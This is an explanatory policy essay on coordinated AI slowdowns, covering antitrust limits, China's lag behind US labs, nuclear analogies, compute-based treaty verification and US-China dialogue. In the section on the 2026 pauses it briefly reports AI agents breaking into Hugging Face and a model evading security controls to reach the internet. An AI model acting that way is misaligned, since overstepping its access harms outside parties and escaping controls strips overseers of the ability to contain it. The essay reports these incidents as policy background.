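Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A law that bound all the companies would remove this problem and would also answer the claim that someone else will build it anyway within the United States, but it would not bind China. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, though his company earns its money by selling the chips.

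So far the American government has asked for supervision of AI but not for slower development. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What the pauses of 2026 showed

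OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work during 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one of them had evaded security controls and reached the internet. By contrast, Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay from November to January.

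Competitors did not stop with them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding ability. But Google must have started work on those models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so their release doesn't show that Google took advantage of the pause.

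Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists a new Claude model released on 22 September and two more on 9 November. It also objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't check the new one. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying the training and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic is the only source for its length.

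A longer delay gives slightly better evidence. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. This supports the claim that someone else will build it anyway, as far as American companies are concerned. They were already building similar models, so they could catch up without starting anything new.

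Even if every American company had stopped for six weeks, the change in their lead over China might not have shown up in estimates of that lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate of about 7 months. If China had continued at full speed during the stop, it would have gained a month and a half, which is less than the difference between these estimates.

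### Would China keep going at the same speed?

Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones by training models on the answers of American models (distillation), reading American research and copying techniques that have already worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to cycling behind another rider to avoid the wind. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow.

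Suppose the United States is 7 months ahead and slows to a fraction a of its usual speed, while China moves at a fraction b. China catches up after 7/(b − a) months, or never if b is no greater than a.

| China's speed after the US slows | US stops completely | US goes at half speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full speed | 7 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 9 months | 28 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | Never |

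People who make the rival claim usually assume the top row. If China depends on American progress, the lower rows are more realistic, and a slowdown could last longer than the present lead. Nobody has measured b, though, and it would probably change as China approached the frontier and had less to copy. Chinese developers might also respond to a slowdown by doing more of their own research.

ChinaTalk considers two forms of slowdown. Limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, since China is short of chips and each improvement takes several times more computing. If companies instead kept building but released their models later, China would have fewer new models to learn from, and the true gap might even grow. But delaying releases would not slow the development of the most advanced models, so it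 would do little about the danger that Amodei and the employees describe.

Scher and colleagues are less optimistic. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which corresponds to the top row of the table. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt, so they have no incentive to exaggerate the value of an American lead.

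### Whether the nuclear comparison is fair

People who apply this history to AI most often cite nuclear weapons, but many researchers think the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. The usual objections are that a nuclear weapon has one main purpose while AI has thousands, that private companies lead AI development, that software is easier to hide than uranium, and that AI changes much faster. Governments in 1945 had also seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

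Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if it isn't close. It can provide concepts for describing a rivalry, help people avoid policies that failed, or make an ambitious proposal seem worth discussing. Differences may also explain why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This defence is reasonable, but it covers only some uses of the comparison. We cannot predict how many countries will build dangerous AI from the fact that few built nuclear weapons. The conditions that helped or prevented restraint are more useful, because we can check whether AI meets them and because they also come from other cases, such as gas, encryption and refrigerants.

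### Value and the number of developers

Governments were most willing to give up weapons for which they had substitutes. By that standard, AI looks hard to give up. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has called for a pause, told the Senate that AI able to do everything people can do would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that Russell didn't explain the figure, but even a tiny fraction of it would attract investors. Armed forces want AI too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use it to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

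But a system that its owner can't control may be worth much less than one that works as intended. An agreement could also preserve most of AI's present value. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, while restricting the training of more powerful ones and the research that leads to them. Companies might save money, because each new model costs more than the last. The makers of CFCs accepted a ban more easily when their competitors had to obey it too. However, they could sell a substitute, and it isn't clear that investors would regard today's AI as a substitute for superintelligence.

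The number of developers is more favourable to restraint. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which few organisations can afford. The leading companies are in the United States and China, so two governments could restrain most of them. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between these two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up.

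That advantage disappears once somebody has trained a dangerous model. The same model can run on a few chips, Barnett explains, and the files that define the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government can't prove to its rival that it has deleted every copy. Controlling AI at that stage would be much more like controlling encryption than nuclear weapons, so an agreement would have to come before training.

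### Visible chips and hidden algorithms

Large computing sites are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories. They use a great deal of power, satellites can photograph them, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this gives governments real leverage. Hatz describes a similar argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks that if governments focus on chips and prepare verification methods early, checking compliance with an AI agreement could become a problem like the one they have already managed with nuclear weapons.

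Chips are harder to detect than uranium in one respect, because they aren't radioactive. People already smuggle them, and governments might hide some at military sites. Algorithms are even harder to monitor. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that as algorithms improve, any chips that escape control become more powerful.

This could matter quickly under the draft treaty, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. That seems a safe margin for an unmonitored group of chips.

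But better algorithms reduce the number of calculations that a given ability requires. Barnett cites estimates that this number falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ calculations today, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Developers could train it within the limit after about 4.2 years at the slower rate, or about 1.1 years at the faster rate.

The treaty would therefore also restrict research that improves algorithms. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and Barnett thinks a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed because there are so few. That scarcity would help less if AI could do the research itself. Barnett also co-wrote the treaty, so his paper is not independent support for its plan. This also makes his warnings about its weaknesses more persuasive.

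### Civilian uses and a clear limit

Armies, hospitals and online shops can all use the same AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe found that states rarely agreed on limits when a technology was both widely used and hard to separate from civilian versions, and AI seems to belong in that group. An inspector at a data centre might also learn commercial or military secrets, so Coe and Vaynman would expect governments to refuse inspections.

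Supporters of a treaty answer that inspectors only need to tell training from ordinary use, whoever owns the chips, and not military models from civilian ones. Barnett thinks devices built into the chips could eventually do this without revealing much else, but the existing ones are prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by a government. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors were looking at weapons, though, and did not have to enter much of the civilian economy.

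A training limit of 10²⁴ calculations is clear, more like the tonnage limits on battleships than the old rules on submarines, which depended on what the submarine was doing. It is a weaker measure of danger, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it.

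Limits on what a model can do might correspond more closely to the danger, but companies could dispute them more easily. OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this measure in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

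An agreement would also need a clear way to end, because few people want to ban advanced AI forever. Finke examined nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke suggests a fixed period of restraint. Governments would set up an organisation at the start, and when the period ended it would specify the conditions under which developers could safely go further. In an emergency, a country could leave earlier with notice of four months, which is about how long companies have taken to build a large data centre. Such a clause might make governments more willing to join, but it would also let any of them restart the race within months.

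### Whether rivals fear the same thing

Restraint is easier when each side would rather nobody had the technology, as in the earlier model, but both sides must believe that this is so. The employees' statement and the companies' essays show that many people who build AI in the United States worry about losing control of it. American and Chinese officials have also begun to talk. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

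In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting that month that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but didn't put this in any written statement.

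None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and Trump refuses to slow down. A warning channel would help both countries even if they kept racing. One researcher Hatz reviews thinks a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

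Even people who fear superintelligence disagree about what to do first. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

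Carlsmith thinks governments should prepare the means to stop AI development, but worries that a badly designed agreement would concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. If inspectors also had to approve new models, countries might have to share secret algorithms with one another, which would make them less likely to accept an agreement.

Lifland's plan depends on China believing that the pause is real. Some Soviet scientists did not believe Nixon when he said the United States was giving up biological weapons, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a company's statement about its training schedule. Governments could offer stronger evidence by disconnecting chips from power and letting the other side's inspectors check. Barnett treats this as a last resort, because the chips' owners could not run their existing models either.
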